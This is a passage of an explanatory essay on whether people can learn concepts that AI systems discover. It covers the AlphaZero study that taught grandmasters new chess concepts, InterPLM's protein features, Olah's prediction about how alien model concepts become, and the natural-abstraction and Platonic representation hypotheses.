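Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. These figures seem inconsistent. If the eight rises and two falls produce a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Chance is still not a very likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's numbers imply.

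The study also had no control group, which is a bigger problem. After a dozen surprising answers, a player might start looking for surprising moves in general and score better without having learned any particular concept. The researchers accept that this may have contributed to the improvement, but they argue that players at this level look for such moves all the time, so the effect should be smaller for them than for weaker players.

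Schut and colleagues had a control for the student network, and a similar one would have helped with the grandmasters. A player could study AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and then take a test on another. If the score rose as much as on a test of the studied concept, the player would have learned something about AlphaZero's style rather than about the concept. Schut and colleagues describe their experiment as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

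### The long way to e3

In one puzzle, White is about to make its ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which follows the ordinary advice to bring out pieces and control the center. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black can drive the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to move in both, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

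That pawn determines whether White can later give up its queen. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles and play continues

11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

White captures a knight, a pawn, another knight and a bishop, and loses a knight and the queen. Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3 and a queen as 9, so the totals are

captured: 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 10

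lost: 3 + 9 = 12

White ends up two points of material behind, with no immediate way to win them back. White is still better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is then vulnerable enough to compensate, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7.

Strong players know how to provoke a weakness and when to sacrifice a queen, but Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero combines the two ideas in a new way. A queen sacrifice normally brings a quick gain, such as checkmate, but here White continues developing its pieces. The player who studied this concept called one of its ideas useful but "not natural", and improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

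In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and five moves later offers a pawn from in front of its own king. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They calculated how the concept relates to ones that people had already labeled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Those labels are far too broad to define the concept, since players do both in almost every game.

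Schut and colleagues argue that any description would make a concept sound like existing ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term, much as Hewitt and colleagues propose. They therefore used examples and never defined their concepts in words.

### Concept or calculation?

The Lichess post questions whether the grandmasters learned new concepts. Its author thinks players often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject the right move because they overlook one reply several moves later. To choose g5 for the reason above, a player has to foresee the queen sacrifice and judge the resulting position correctly both with the pawn on h6 and with it on h7. AlphaZero may have found the move by calculating better than grandmasters, rather than by using a concept they lack.

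This objection seems right about the first round of puzzles, where players could easily have missed moves by miscalculating. It explains the later improvement less well, because studying a few solutions is unlikely to make a world-class player much better at calculating. The solutions could have shown players which odd-looking moves deserve a closer look, which would be useful even if it is less than a new concept. Without a control group, we can't tell how specific that knowledge was.

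It would help to show players new positions, some of them prototypes of a concept, and ask which belong together, because this test needs no calculation. Researchers could also remove the concept vector from AlphaZero's activations and check whether AlphaZero still chooses g5, since neither of the two filters establishes that its choice depends on the vector.

If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, the concepts are like the difference between identical twins, in that people can learn them from examples without being able to state a rule. The five concepts that brought no improvement might be harder to grasp, but with only four puzzles before the teaching and about four after, the lack of improvement might equally be due to chance.

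### Naming protein features from a database

Protein models, by contrast, learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Nobody can read these sequences like a sentence, but biologists have spent decades recording what particular stretches of proteins do. InterPLM (Simon and Zou, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features in a protein model, then compares where each feature is active with annotations in a database. If a feature is active wherever the database marks a certain kind of binding site, researchers can name the feature after that annotation.

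The annotations work a little like the Greek on the Rosetta Stone, except that they cover only what biologists have already recorded. A feature that matches no annotation could reflect unknown biology or an error in the autoencoder, and a laboratory experiment might show which. Chess also has labels for familiar concepts, but for unfamiliar ones Schut and colleagues had to rely on players' ability to learn them.

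### How alien should we expect concepts to be?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a prediction made well before the grandmasters saw the puzzles. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, expected models to become harder to understand as they improved, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models are easy to understand. Slightly better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. Stronger models have clearer concepts, as Olah had found when comparing two image classifiers. Somewhere around human level, he expected the concepts to remain clear but become increasingly alien.

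AlphaZero is far stronger than any human player, so it should be on the final downward slope. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a related program for Go, Olah called any answer wild speculation but hoped people could understand its abstractions with effort. Olah expected the slope to consist of very useful ideas that are increasingly hard to learn. The chess study fits this description fairly well, since the grandmasters found the ideas difficult but seemed to learn some of them.

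But a single program can't show whether human concepts explain more or less of a network's activations as it gets stronger. AlphaZero's earlier versions would be a better test, because they range from random play to superhuman strength. If Olah is right, the share explained should rise until about human level and then fall. Hubinger also suspects that this fall only reflects the limits of unaided humans, and that people with AI assistance might continue to understand stronger models.

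Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline within a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift toward alien representations. But these layers are closer to the choice of a move, so they may instead have dropped information that the network no longer needs. Olah also predicted a decline from weaker to stronger models, not from early to late layers.

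In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI systems don't think in the concepts we use and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He includes the language models of the time, which were trained on an enormous amount of human text. If he is right, a program that learned nothing from people should be at least as alien, so the piece values and other familiar concepts in AlphaZero count against his claim.

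The AlphaZero results don't rule out useful concepts that are too strange to teach. The study kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so any that were too strange to teach this way would have been among the 97.6% of vectors the researchers discarded. Most of those were probably familiar or useless, but a few may have been neither. Chess is also much narrower than the real world, and its rules reward the same things whoever is playing, so the real world may leave more room for different concepts.

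### Two arguments for common ground

Wentworth (2021) gives a reason to expect people and machines to share concepts in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. A balloon contains a vast number of air molecules, but its size, temperature and pressure are nearly all you need to predict how it affects anything across the room. The hypothesis is that for much of the world, a short summary of a thing contains everything relevant far away, that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

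Piece values are a good example from chess. The exact squares the pieces occupy now will hardly matter in twenty moves, but an extra rook probably will. People and AlphaZero independently discovered this way of summarizing a position, as the hypothesis predicts.

The newly discovered concepts test the hypothesis less well. If grandmasters can learn them, they may be natural abstractions that people had overlooked, but a failure to learn them could still be blamed on the teaching examples. To make the hypothesis testable, someone would have to specify in advance which concepts are natural. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* also objects that languages, cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions, even though people have nearly identical cognitive architectures.

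Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar prediction for neural networks. They argue that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. Their reasons are that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best ones, and that training favors simple solutions.

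To test this, Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they listed its nearest neighbors in both models and calculated what share of the neighbors the two lists had in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which is fewer than two shared neighbors in lists of ten. That is well above chance, since two unrelated lists of ten from a collection of 1,000 items would share about 0.1 neighbors on average. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement.

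Later papers are more skeptical. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with this nearest-neighbor measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the challenge in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation.

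Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which helps to show what one should expect in chess. They imagine two systems that observe the same events in different ways, without losing any information. Each learns to treat events as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For events a and b, the similarity approaches

log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

plus a constant. The probabilities belong to the events and not to the way a system observes them, so both systems end up with the same similarities.

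People and AlphaZero both see the whole board, so neither loses information, but they learn from different games. Suppose a weakened king and a long-term queen sacrifice each occur in 10% of positions. By chance, they would occur together in 1%. If they occur together in 1% of human positions and 4% of AlphaZero's, the formula gives log 1 = 0 for people and log 4 for AlphaZero, so AlphaZero would represent the two ideas as related. This would fit the researchers' suggestion that people have prior biases about which concepts matter in a position, while AlphaZero has formed its own connections between concepts and positions.

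AlphaZero is not a clean test of the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that are good at many tasks, because a specialized system may do better with shortcuts or with representations that have little to do with reality. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict that AlphaZero would learn human concepts, and finding alien ones wouldn't contradict it.

### Solutions that people can read

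Mathematics also offers some evidence that people can understand what AI systems discover. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. One program built a set of 512 points on an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest previously known set had 496. In a related problem, the researchers read the code, noticed a symmetry in the solution and used it to find better ones. But FunSearch was designed to write code, so people can read its solutions whatever representations the model used to find them. An AI system's proofs are also readable by design, since mathematicians accept a proof only if they can follow it or a proof checker can verify it. A reader can understand every line,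 and so why the theorem is true, without learning what led the model to try that construction. Similarly, people can read AlphaZero's moves, but Schut and colleagues had to search its activations for the plans behind them.
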